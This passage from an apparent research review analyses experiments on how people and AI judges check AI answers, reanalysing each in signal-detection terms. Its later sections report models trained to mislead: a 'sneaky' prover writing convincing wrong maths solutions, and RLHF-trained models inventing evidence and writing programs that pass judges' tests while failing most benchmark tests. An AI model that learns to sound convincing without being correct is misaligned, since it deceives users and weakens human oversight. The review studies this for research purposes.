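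Of these studies, only Benk and Miller's reports d′ and c. For the others, the values below are computed from each paper's acceptance rates, pooled over everyone who saw a format. Their margins of error are rough because they treat every judgment as independent.

### Hard questions and a negative d′

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. Participants saw the answer of a fictional AI called Theta and then chose their own. Choosing the same answer as Theta counts as accepting it. Theta's answers came alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. Everyone saw one correct and one wrong answer in each of these four formats, so each format has two acceptance rates, each based on 308 judgments.

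When Theta gave only its answer, people accepted 67.2% of the correct answers and 78.2% of the wrong ones. The computed d′ is −0.33, with a margin of error of about 0.2, and c is −0.61. The negative d′ means people did worse than chance at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

This happened because the researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong. They wrote 32 questions based on two National Geographic Kids books of surprising facts and asked 50 people to answer them without help. They kept only the 12 questions that fewer than half of them got right. With two possible answers, random guessing is right about half the time, so a score well below half means most people share a mistaken hunch. One question asks whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. About half do, but Brazil is so large that "yes" sounds plausible.

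A judge who sees only the answer "yes" has to rely mostly on this hunch, so wrong answers look more convincing than correct ones, as in the bat-and-ball puzzle.

Kim and colleagues looked for questions that people couldn't answer without the AI, and they warn that this choice probably explains the preference for wrong answers. Ordinary questions might well give a positive d′. We can still compare the formats with each other, because the researchers assigned them at random to the same 12 questions. But the size of the differences may not carry over to other questions, because there are more mistakes for a source to correct when most people start out with the wrong idea.

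### Explanations that argue for the answer

In this experiment, explanations mainly made people more trusting. Adding an explanation to Theta's answer raised acceptance from 67.2% to 78.2% for correct answers and from 78.2% to 82.8% for wrong ones. The criterion c fell from −0.61 to −0.86, while d′ rose from −0.33 to −0.17, a change that could easily be chance. Adding an explanation to answers that already had sources lowered c by a similar amount, from −0.55 to −0.79, and again hardly changed d′.

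Kim and colleagues found a significant interaction between explanations and the AI's correctness when they analyzed people's *accuracy*. Explanations raised accuracy when Theta was right and lowered it when Theta was wrong, which is what a shift in trust would do. A change in sensitivity would appear as an interaction with correctness in the analysis of *agreement* with Theta, where the researchers report a significant interaction for sources but none for explanations. They analyzed agreement in log-odds, a scale that stretches percentages near 0 and 100 much as z does, so this test largely avoids the problem with interactions in percentage points.

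The exam-problem experiment by Palod and colleagues is harder to interpret. Judges who saw only the answer could barely tell correct answers from wrong ones, with a d′ of 0.16. A one-sided explanation arguing for the answer raised acceptance of both correct and wrong answers, though more for correct ones, giving a computed d′ of 0.44. The model's full reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers about as much but barely changed acceptance of wrong ones, giving a computed d′ of 0.57.

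Palod and colleagues conclude that the full reasoning and the one-sided explanation both persuade people without informing them, increasing acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures don't support this for the full reasoning, which increased acceptance only of correct answers. Both formats moved c toward acceptance, by 0.20 for the reasoning and 0.24 for the explanation, but d′ also rose. Each rate is based on only about 100 judgments, so the differences in d′ have a margin of error of about 0.5. The experiment is too small to show whether these formats improved discrimination, made people more trusting, or did both.

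Participants' ratings of the reasoning give clearer evidence of persuasion. After each verdict, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Acceptance rates can be calculated from the published figures. When participants said the reasoning had helped, they accepted about 89% of correct answers and 84% of wrong ones (d′ 0.21, c −1.11). When they said it hadn't, they accepted about 53% and 22% (d′ 0.82, c 0.35). However, some may have called the reasoning unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

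Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to office work. An AI had extracted facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, from three news articles about threatened animals. Each of 162 people judged 15 of the AI's answers, of which 30% were wrong on average. A third of the participants could open the full article, another third saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the rest saw an explanation written by a language model.

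The paper gives accuracy and overall acceptance for each group, from which both acceptance rates can be recovered.

| Checking aid | Accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 91% | 26% | 1.97 | −0.35 |
| Three passages | 83.1% | 84% | 19% | 1.87 | −0.07 |
| Explanation | 80.8% | 98% | 60% | 1.83 | −1.15 |

People with explanations missed 60% of the errors, more than twice as many as people with the full article. Irons and colleagues rightly call this inappropriate reliance, but it doesn't show that people with explanations were worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In the model, if readers of the full article relaxed their criterion enough to accept 60% of the wrong answers, they would accept about 99% of the correct ones, close to the 98% that people with explanations accepted.

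The d′ for explanations is fragile because judges accepted nearly 100% of the correct answers. It would be 1.6 if 28% of the answers in that group had been wrong instead of 30%, and 2.3 if 32% had been. The trust shift is large in all these cases.

The instructions may have caused some of this effect. The researchers had asked the language model to justify each answer, but they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain its judgment. Anyone who believed this had good reason to treat a favorable explanation as a second opinion. The model sometimes objected to wrong answers despite being told to justify them. The researchers kept these objections in, which probably helped participants catch some of the errors.

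People were also faster with explanations, averaging 25 seconds per correct judgment, compared with 46 seconds with the full article. If both kinds of error matter equally, the best criterion for judges with a d′ of 1.83 and 30% wrong answers is about −0.46. Using that criterion would raise their accuracy from 81% to about 84%, close to the 86% people reached with the full article. A warning might therefore recover most of the accuracy lost by replacing the article with an explanation, though people who heed it might slow down.

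### Sources, passages and full documents

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources had a different effect from explanations. When links to sources were added to a bare answer, acceptance of correct answers rose from 67.2% to 73.4% and acceptance of wrong ones fell from 78.2% to 68.2%. Because the rates moved in opposite directions, a change in the criterion can't explain the result. d′ rose by 0.49, with a margin of error of about 0.3.

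This is the clearest gain in sensitivity in any of these experiments, but it raised d′ only to 0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero. The sources offset people's mistaken hunches, but people still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

One reason is that most people didn't read the sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When people did click, they accepted 81.7% of correct answers and 63.0% of wrong ones, for a d′ of 0.57. When they had links but didn't click, the rates were 74.8% and 75.8%, and d′ was about zero. People who click may be more careful in general, and they also spent twice as long on each question, so the links may not explain all of this difference.

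These sources were better than many that people will encounter. Kim and colleagues found that all of them were real and relevant and that they tended to be accurate, but cite other research in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate citations and a chatbot invented sources. Some participants said that an answer seemed more credible just because it had links, so bad links might increase trust without helping people tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

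The comparison with bare answers is also weakened because everyone saw all four formats, so an answer without links may have looked suspicious next to the others. In the final questionnaire, 29 people said they had disagreed with Theta because it gave no sources. People who saw only bare answers might have trusted them more. This suspicion should mainly affect c, since links were missing equally often from correct and wrong answers.

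Irons and colleagues found that short passages worked about as well as the full article. With short passages, people took 33 seconds to judge an answer instead of 46, and their d′ was only 0.1 lower. They were also somewhat more skeptical, accepting 65% of all answers instead of 71.5%. With 30% wrong answers, their criterion would be best if a false acceptance were about twice as harmful as a false rejection. That seems reasonable for someone building a scientific dataset, where accepted errors may never be discovered.

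Passages may work less well when an answer draws on several parts of an article. For lists and summaries, such as the threats an animal faces, people shown passages were less accurate than people shown the full article, although the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.08). People shown passages also accepted fewer of these answers, and the researchers suggest they may have rejected answers they couldn't fully confirm from three paragraphs.

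Because no group in this experiment saw the answers alone, its results can be used to compare the three aids with each other but not to measure how much any of them improved discrimination. The values of d′ were probably high because the wrong answers were easy to check. For example, one placed a Scottish study in Canada, and anyone with the article could look up the location.

### Arguments against the answer

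In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, showing judges arguments both for and against an answer raised their acceptance of correct answers and lowered their acceptance of wrong ones, each by about 7 points. Discrimination (d′) rose from 0.16 to 0.54, while response bias (c) stayed almost the same. The researchers say this was the only format that truly improved discrimination.

The gain of 0.38 in d′ is within the margin of error of about 0.5, although the pattern is consistent with a gain in sensitivity and would be valuable if it held up in a larger study. The full reasoning had a slightly higher d′ than the two-sided arguments. The two formats differed mainly in bias, with a c of −0.19 for the arguments and −0.39 for the reasoning. On problems that people said they couldn't solve, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone, 56.7% with arguments on both sides and 58.9% with the full reasoning.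 These figures are no evidence that two-sided arguments help such people more than the full reasoning does.

Arguments against an AI's answer might help judges because a language model that has to criticize a wrong answer may find the actual mistake, but if the answer is correct it has to invent one. In one example from the paper, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the arguments against its answer mostly describe mistakes that someone *could* make, such as forgetting a factor of one half. A careful reader might notice that the solution contains none of these mistakes, but a less careful one might just see a list of objections and become more skeptical.

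An explanation can also contain evidence against its own answer. When Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT write explanations for the wrong answers, three of the 12 explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

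None of the explanations for correct answers contained a contradiction, so there is no acceptance rate for correct answers with contradictory explanations, and d′ can't be calculated. The three questions with contradictory explanations may also have been easier to get right. Still, if contradictions occur mostly in explanations of wrong answers, as they did here, a tool that pointed them out should improve discrimination. If the tool also flagged many harmless slips in explanations of correct answers, it might only make people more skeptical.

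### Displays of the AI's uncertainty

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people to answer eight hard medical questions with an AI's help. The participants had university degrees but no medical jobs, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers and explanations, and the others saw the same text with an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading that marked uncertain words. Participants could also follow links and search the web, which may be why d′ was already 0.90 without an uncertainty display.

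Shading the uncertain words made people more likely to accept answers, both correct and wrong. Acceptance rose from 82.7% to 88.6% for correct answers and from 51.7% to 57.3% for wrong ones. The criterion c fell from −0.49 to −0.70. Sensitivity (d′) rose slightly to 1.02, but this could easily be chance. Perhaps people took the unshaded words as confirmed, although the experiment didn't test this.

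Showing people scores for each reasoning step did not noticeably change d′ or c. But people who saw the scores searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group without them. They may have relied on the scores instead of checking.

With a single score for the whole answer, acceptance fell to 76.6% for correct answers and rose to 55.1% for wrong ones, so d′ dropped by 0.30 to 0.60. The margin of error on that drop is about 0.4. A second, slightly different set of acceptance rates in the paper gives a drop of 0.41. Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant interaction between the display and the AI's correctness. The score may have made discrimination worse, but a larger study would have to confirm it.

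An uncertainty display can improve discrimination only if the AI's uncertainty is higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. The researchers note that language models are often overconfident when they are wrong, and say they deliberately did not select answers with good uncertainty estimates. They also balanced the questions by how uncertain the AI was. If high uncertainty was as common among correct answers as among wrong ones, the uncertainty scores did not indicate correctness, and judges were best off ignoring them.

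*MEET YOUR NEW COLLE(AI)GUE* (Braun, Greve and colleagues, 2022) tested a display that did track correctness. In the study, 187 people, mostly students, checked 50 pieces of information that an AI had supposedly copied from five CVs. Some participants saw colors and lines linking each item to its place in the CV, along with the AI's certainty, which was low only for items that were wrong. Participants who saw this display found 93.2% of the errors, compared with 88.1% for the others.

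Sensitivity probably improved, because the cue was so helpful. But Braun and colleagues measured only the share of errors found, and d′ and c can't be calculated without the false rejection rate.

The same experiment offers some evidence that the prevalence effect extends to checking an AI's work. People missed 6.2% of the errors when 20 of the 50 items were wrong, and 12.3% when only five were. Showing a few items at a time seemed to help when errors were rare, raising the share found from 84.4% to 90.6%. Again, it isn't clear whether people became better at spotting errors or more willing to report them.

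*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023), by much of the same team, reports two further experiments on checking extracted information. The first varied what people learned before they started checking, and the second varied how the information looked during the task. Both changes significantly affected error detection, but this result alone doesn't show whether sensitivity, bias or both changed.

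*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares ordinary reasoning with reasoning designed to help users check it. Its two performance measures are the share of all answers that people classified correctly and the share of wrong answers that the AI corrected after a person's feedback. An increase in either measure would not show whether people had become better at telling correct answers from wrong ones or only more skeptical.

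### Recommendations and a different signal

The signal in Benk and Miller's experiment was the presence of a theme in a set of 16 words, not the correctness of an AI answer, so the drop in c that they found doesn't directly measure trust in the AI.

The experiment compared five designs. One group worked alone. A second saw only an AI's recommendation, a third saw the recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and a fourth saw it with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. The AI was right 70% of the time.

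All three kinds of recommendation lowered c, and the drop was 0.21 when the recommendation came with the exploration tool. Accuracy and d′ didn't differ significantly between the five designs. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had a c only 0.09 lower than people who worked alone, which could be chance (p = 0.14). Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations lower the amount of evidence people demand.

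A lower c here means people said "the theme is present" more often. It doesn't mean they accepted more of the AI's answers, because the AI sometimes recommended saying the theme was absent. Someone who accepted that recommendation when it was wrong would make a miss, not a false alarm.

People could even have kept their own standard of evidence and sometimes copied the AI. Suppose someone working alone has a d′ of 1 and a c of 1.16, the baseline in this experiment. They then adopt the AI's recommendation in a random tenth of cases, and the AI is 70% accurate whether or not the theme is present. Their c falls by about 0.17 and their d′ by less than 0.1. This is close to what happened with plain recommendations, which lowered c by 0.19. To tell copying from a lower standard of evidence, researchers would need to know how often people followed "present" and "absent" recommendations, with correct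 and incorrect ones counted separately.

Benk and Miller also report that people who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but did not differ in c. They infer that experts are just as susceptible to the shift in criterion, but this doesn't follow, because experts and novices could have the same average criterion across all five designs even if recommendations shifted the novices' criterion more. Testing the claim would require comparing the size of the shift in the two groups.

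### Comparing the formats

Comparing d′ across experiments is a poor way to tell which format is best. Judges in the study by Irons and colleagues had a d′ near 2 because they could look up the facts, while those in the study by Kim and colleagues had a d′ near zero because the questions were misleading. The last column of the table therefore compares each format only with the first one listed for the same study.

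Sources are the only format with a clear gain in sensitivity. "Unclear" means that the data are too imprecise to separate a change in sensitivity from a change in bias, or that the study didn't measure both error rates.

| Study | Format | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues: 125 people, 50% wrong | Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | – |
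| | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | Unclear |
| | Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | Unclear |
| | Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | Unclear |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | Unclear, but sensitivity may have improved |
| Irons and colleagues: 162 people, 30% wrong | Full article | 91% | 26% | 1.97 | −0.35 | – |
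| | Three passages | 84% | 19% | 1.87 | −0.07 | Small skepticism shift |
| | Explanation | 98% | 60% | 1.83 | −1.15 | Large trust shift |
| Kim and colleagues: 308 people, 50% wrong | Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 | – |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 | Trust shift |
| | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 | Better sensitivity |
| | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 | Better sensitivity and more trust |
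| Villavicencio and colleagues: 192 people, 50% wrong | No uncertainty shown | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 | −0.49 | – |
| | Score for whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 | −0.43 | Unclear, but sensitivity may have fallen |
| | Score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 | −0.48 | No clear change |
| | Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 | −0.70 | Trust shift |
| Braun and colleagues: 187 people, 10% or 40% wrong | Plain display | Not reported | 11.9% | – | – | – |
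| | Colors and certainty | Not reported | 6.8% | – | – | Unclear |
| Benk and Miller: 290 people, AI wrong 30% of the time; signal is a theme | No AI | – | – | Not reported | 1.16 | – |
| | Recommendation | – | – | No significant change | 0.97 | "Present" more often |
| | Recommendation and explanation | – | – | No significant change | 0.82 | "Present" more often |
| | Recommendation and exploration | – | – | No significant change | 0.95 | "Present" more often |
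| | Exploration only | – | – | No significant change | 1.07 | No clear change |

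## Experiments on answers trained to be checkable or convincing

Explanations, sources and uncertainty displays are added to an existing answer. Developers can also train the model itself to give answers that are easier to check or that win more approval from people. Two experiments from 2024 tested how such training affects human judges. Both used models that are now old, and the follow-up work on each did not involve human judges.

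### Training against a weaker checker

Kirchner and colleagues trained a large language model (the prover) to solve grade-school maths problems so that a much smaller model (the verifier) could check its solutions. In each round, they first trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. They then trained the prover in two roles. It received a high reward in the helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier rated as convincing, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier rated as convincing. The next verifier was also trained on these sneaky solutions, so verifiers became harder to fool over the rounds.

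The researchers use the verifier as a stand-in for a person, hoping that people short on time can also check solutions that a weak model can check. The method worked when training the prover took roughly 60 to 1,000 times as much computing power as training the verifier. The solutions became hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover or 10,000 times smaller, although the researchers say that badly chosen training settings may have contributed.

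For comparison, they trained another prover only to get the right answer. It solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

The researchers then asked 75 contractors to judge solutions from the different provers, with 45 seconds for each solution. The contractors made 15,983 judgments, and each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and wrong solutions from each prover. They didn't learn whether their judgments were right, and their pay didn't depend on accuracy. The researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

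These judges were less accurate and slower to reach a correct verdict on solutions from the prover trained only for correctness than on those from the starting model. With the helpful prover, their accuracy and speed improved over the rounds. By the end, they judged its solutions about as accurately as the starting model's, even though the helpful prover solved many more problems.

### What 70% accuracy can mean

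The balance between correct and wrong solutions matters because the provers differed in skill. In a balanced set, mean accuracy equals balanced accuracy, which doesn't rise just because a better prover writes fewer wrong solutions.

But Kirchner and colleagues report only mean accuracy, in the figures and the appendix as well as the main text, so d′ and c can't be calculated. All of these judges have a balanced accuracy of 70%:

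| Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5% | 1.52 | 0.89 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| 95% | 55% | 1.52 | −0.89 |
| 99% | 59% | 2.10 | −1.28 |

Among judges with 70% accuracy, the unbiased judge has the lowest d′, 1.05, and d′ grows without limit as acceptance of correct solutions approaches 100%. The judge who accepts 95% of correct solutions and 55% of wrong ones has a d′ of 1.52. An unbiased judge with the same d′ would be almost 78% accurate. Judge bias alone could therefore produce a difference of nearly 8 points in accuracy between two provers.

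This could matter for the prover trained only for correctness. Suppose judges accept 80% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones from the starting model, but only 44% of correct solutions and 3% of wrong ones when the solutions are long and garbled. Their accuracy would fall from 80% to 70% with no change in d′, because they would have become more skeptical without becoming worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones.

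The scoring makes this more plausible. The researchers counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, but they told judges to assess the whole solution. A judge who rejected a solution because its reasoning made no sense would have been following the instructions, yet would have made a false rejection if the final answer was right. Such rejections may account for some of the lost accuracy.

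The time limit could have shifted bias too. Judges who ran out of time had to guess from what they had read. One judge might well accept a solution after finding no mistake by the halfway point, and another might reject any solution too long to finish. Longer solutions would then change c, but mean accuracy wouldn't show in which direction.

I still expect some of the difference was in sensitivity, because it is hard for judges to find an error in a solution they can't follow.

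Judges also became faster at reaching correct verdicts on the helpful prover's solutions. This is consistent with clearer writing, but judges who accept solutions by default are also fast.

Balance also leaves open how hard the wrong solutions were to spot. The wrong solutions in this test, including the helpful prover's, were honest mistakes. The sneaky prover's solutions appeared only in an earlier pilot, with ten judges and a one-minute limit. Judges' accuracy on them was fairly high but fell over the rounds. Since the sneaky prover learned to write wrong solutions, the decline suggests a rising false acceptance rate, as expected if solutions that fool a small model also fool people. However, judges saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could have caused the decline, although practice would have worked against it. The researchers also call the pilot potentially flawed.

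### Separating solving from explaining

The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. Researchers call this loss the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid it by dividing the work between two models. A solver is trained only for correctness, and a translator then rewrites its solution in a form that a small verifier can check, without changing the final answer.

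The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy barely changed, from 57.0% to 56.9%. A single prover trained in roughly the old way reached 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that this prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may also have lowered its accuracy.

They did no experiments with people and leave these to future work. They observe that the translations generally became shorter and more structured. This could help judges find mistakes, but it could also make every solution look better, including the 43% with a wrong answer.

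### Training on human approval

The usual way to make a model's answers more appealing is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate the model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the first model learns to write outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, the model may learn to write more of them.

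*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. In the first, a model read a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. The judges were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who had three minutes and could consult the passage. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program on test cases of their own.

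For the questions, the researchers used a task-specific reward model trained on people's ratings of arguments about such passages, and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because judges in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

Judges assessed outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They rated their confidence that each output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Only ratings of 75% or more counted as acceptance, so judges who were unsure were counted as rejecting the output.

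| Training | Judges' error rate, before → after | False acceptance rate, before → after | Change in share of outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points | +14.3 points |

The models themselves hardly became more accurate. Judges accepted more of their outputs and made more mistakes in all three cases.

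Judges used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training. On programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so less effort doesn't explain the change. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of judges, depending on the setup, so the result wasn't produced by a few gullible people.

### Reconstructing d′ and c

Wen and colleagues don't report acceptance rates for correct answers, but these can be estimated for the question task. If half of the model's answers are correct, the error rate is the average of the false acceptance and false rejection rates, so

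H = 1 + F − 2 × error rate.

With the task-specific reward, for example, H before training is 1 + 0.410 − 0.858, or 55%.

| Reward | Stage | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | Before | 55% | 41% | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| | After | 48% | 65% | −0.44 | −0.17 |
| General | Before | 65% | 47% | 0.47 | −0.15 |
| | After | 74% | 70% | 0.11 | −0.58 |

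With the task-specific reward, judges accepted more wrong answers and fewer correct ones, which a change in the criterion can't explain. They did worse than chance after the model was trained. With the general reward, judges accepted more wrong answers and more correct ones, and d′ and c both fell. The fall in c alone would have raised their error rate only from 40.8% to about 42%, so most of the rise to 48.2% reflects worse discrimination.

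These values are approximate, partly because the false acceptance rates come only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This makes the before-and-after comparison fairer, but judges may have found these questions unusually hard or easy. The starting model was the same for both rewards, yet its false acceptance rate was 41.0% in one comparison and 46.7% in the other, which gives some idea of how much the choice of questions matters. If each answer received one judgment, the changes in d′ also have a margin of error of about 0.4, so the drop of 0.36 with the general reward is uncertain.

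The reconstruction also implies larger increases in judges' acceptance rate than those reported. The implied increase is 8.5 points after training with the task-specific reward, compared with a reported 6.0, and 16 points with the general reward, compared with a reported 9.4.

Those reported increases allow a check that doesn't use the false acceptance rates. If the share of wrong answers, q, stays the same, the earlier formulas for recovering H and F from accuracy and the share accepted give

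change in F = (change in share accepted + change in error rate) / (2q)

change in H = (change in share accepted − change in error rate) / [2 × (1 − q)].

With half of the answers wrong, the task-specific reward raised F by 21.6 points and lowered H by 9.6. The general reward raised F by 16.8 points and H by only 2.0. Adding these changes to the same starting values gives a d′ of −0.43 for the task-specific reward and 0.10 for the general one, both close to the earlier estimates. But c after training with the general reward is −0.39 instead of −0.58. The fall in sensitivity therefore depends less on which published figures are used than the size of the shift in trust does.

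The same check works for programming. The share of programs accepted rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4, so acceptance of correct programs hardly changed and nearly all of the extra programs accepted were wrong. This holds whatever share of the programs was wrong. If that share was about 65%, the false acceptance rate rose by 22 points, not far from the reported 18.3.

In the signal detection model, this happens if training makes wrong answers look better but doesn't change how correct ones look. The wrong-answer curve moves up toward the correct-answer curve, so d′ falls. c also becomes more negative, as it did with format C, even if judges keep the same cutoff.

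The judges' comments fit this account. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or quoted irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. The model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a judge tried before training. After it, some passed every test that judges wrote, including one that passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The programs also became harder to read, which made judges more dependent on their tests.

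Wen and colleagues also rewarded models for answers that were actually correct, and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. False acceptance rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. On the passage questions, the explanations were generally unconvincing and often left judges unsure. Since "unsure" counted as rejection, this training may have made judges more skeptical of correct answers too, as the unintelligible maths solutions may have done.

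The people in this experiment were probably less trusting than average. The researchers hired 45 freelancers for the question task and dropped ten after a trial, particularly those who blindly agreed with the model. Without this screening, c would probably have been lower both before and after training.

### The dispute over the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that faults in the training code caused much of the misleading behavior. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), but the code cut them off after fewer than 500 during training. GPT-4o rated 86–88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the passage at all. The model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward models couldn't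 detect whether it had, so sounding convincing was the main way left to earn a reward.

Chandna and colleagues used the original code and the general reward and reproduced the original training result, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with a fall from about 52% to 50% in the original experiment.

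When they kept the other changes but again left out part of the passage, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the full passage caused most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern also depended on the older model or its instructions. They didn't test the task-specific reward this way.

In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But in the first version of their critique, the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

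The original researchers replied that the weaknesses in the reward models were deliberate, because they wanted to study what happens when supervision is flawed. They said that they had never rewarded the model for deceiving people, and that cutting off long inputs is common in popular training software. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because people with limited time can't check a long article either.

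The human results give that last point some support, because even with the passage, judges were right about the starting model's answers only 57–59% of the time. But a little information is still more than none, and the paper had described its training pipeline as standard without mentioning the missing text. The critique therefore seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, at least for the question task. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval can reward misleading people, and say this has happened in real products trained on user feedback.

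The critique doesn't invalidate the human error rates, because the judges saw real outputs, had access to the full passage and made the recorded mistakes, and the faults in training didn't change which answers were correct. The error rates still show how well people judge answers from a model that has become more convincing without becoming more accurate, though not how often normal training produces such a model.

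Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study with the corrected model, so nobody knows how people would judge its answers. Its higher accuracy wouldn't by itself make judges less likely to accept its wrong answers. Suppose its arguments were as persuasive as those of the original model trained with the general reward, so that judges accepted 74% of its correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones. With 72% of the answers correct, the judges' pooled accuracy would be about 61%, slightly higher than the 59% with the starting model, but their d′ would fall from 0.47 to 0.11.

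## AI models as judges

Human studies are slow and expensive to repeat. An AI judge can give thousands of verdicts on each format. Because it starts every conversation with no memory of the last one, researchers can also show it the same answer with every kind of explanation, whereas people would remember the answer.

Verdicts from copies of one model are not independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the verdicts of copies of the same Qwen3 model. At a correlation of 0.95, 100 verdicts on the same question carry about as much information as one independent verdict. Researchers gain precision by adding questions and different models, and hardly any by asking the same model the same question again.

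### Explanations shown to 14 multimodal judges

Cai and colleagues showed their judges the same 180 answers about medical images, charts and other pictures in six formats. One format was the bare answer. Three others added a plain justification, the reasoning that the answering model wrote along with its answer, or arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques, from expert endorsement to threats. The two controls added empty filler or an explanation borrowed from a different question in the same field.

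| Format | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 76.7% | 57.6% | – | – |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Model's reasoning | 88.3% | 71.4% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty filler | 74.9% | 54.5% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Explanation of something else | 46.0% | 25.5% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

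All three plausible explanations produced a trust shift. The confidence intervals for the change in c exclude zero, while those for the change in d′ include it. The d′ interval for the plain justification runs from −0.16 to 0.26, so a modest average gain is still possible. These intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of models.

Judges accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when filler was added. Deliberate persuasion worked no better than a plain justification, and the techniques with the most persuasive language were no more effective than the others.

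The controls suggest that judges respond to support for the specific answer, since filler shifted their judgments slightly in the opposite direction. The filler may not have been quite neutral, though. It ended by drawing a conclusion "with moderate confidence", which could have made judges a little more cautious.

The borrowed explanations made judges more skeptical but barely changed d′. Judges caught three-quarters of the wrong answers instead of 42%, but they also rejected more than half of the correct ones. Pooled accuracy rose from 58% to 61%, so accuracy and the share of wrong answers caught could, on their own, give the false impression that an explanation of the wrong picture helps judges check an answer.

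Judges who knew the answer were harder to mislead. On 70 easy questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive arguments still raised their acceptance of deliberately wrong answers from 16% to 23%. All the answers they judged were wrong, so these results can't show whether c or d′ changed.

Highlighting the object named in an answer did not help the judges either. In a further test on photos, Cai and colleagues drew a red box around that object, whether or not the answer was right. Adding the box raised acceptance of wrong answers from 42.5% with an explanation alone to 49.7%, while acceptance of correct answers stayed at about 96%.

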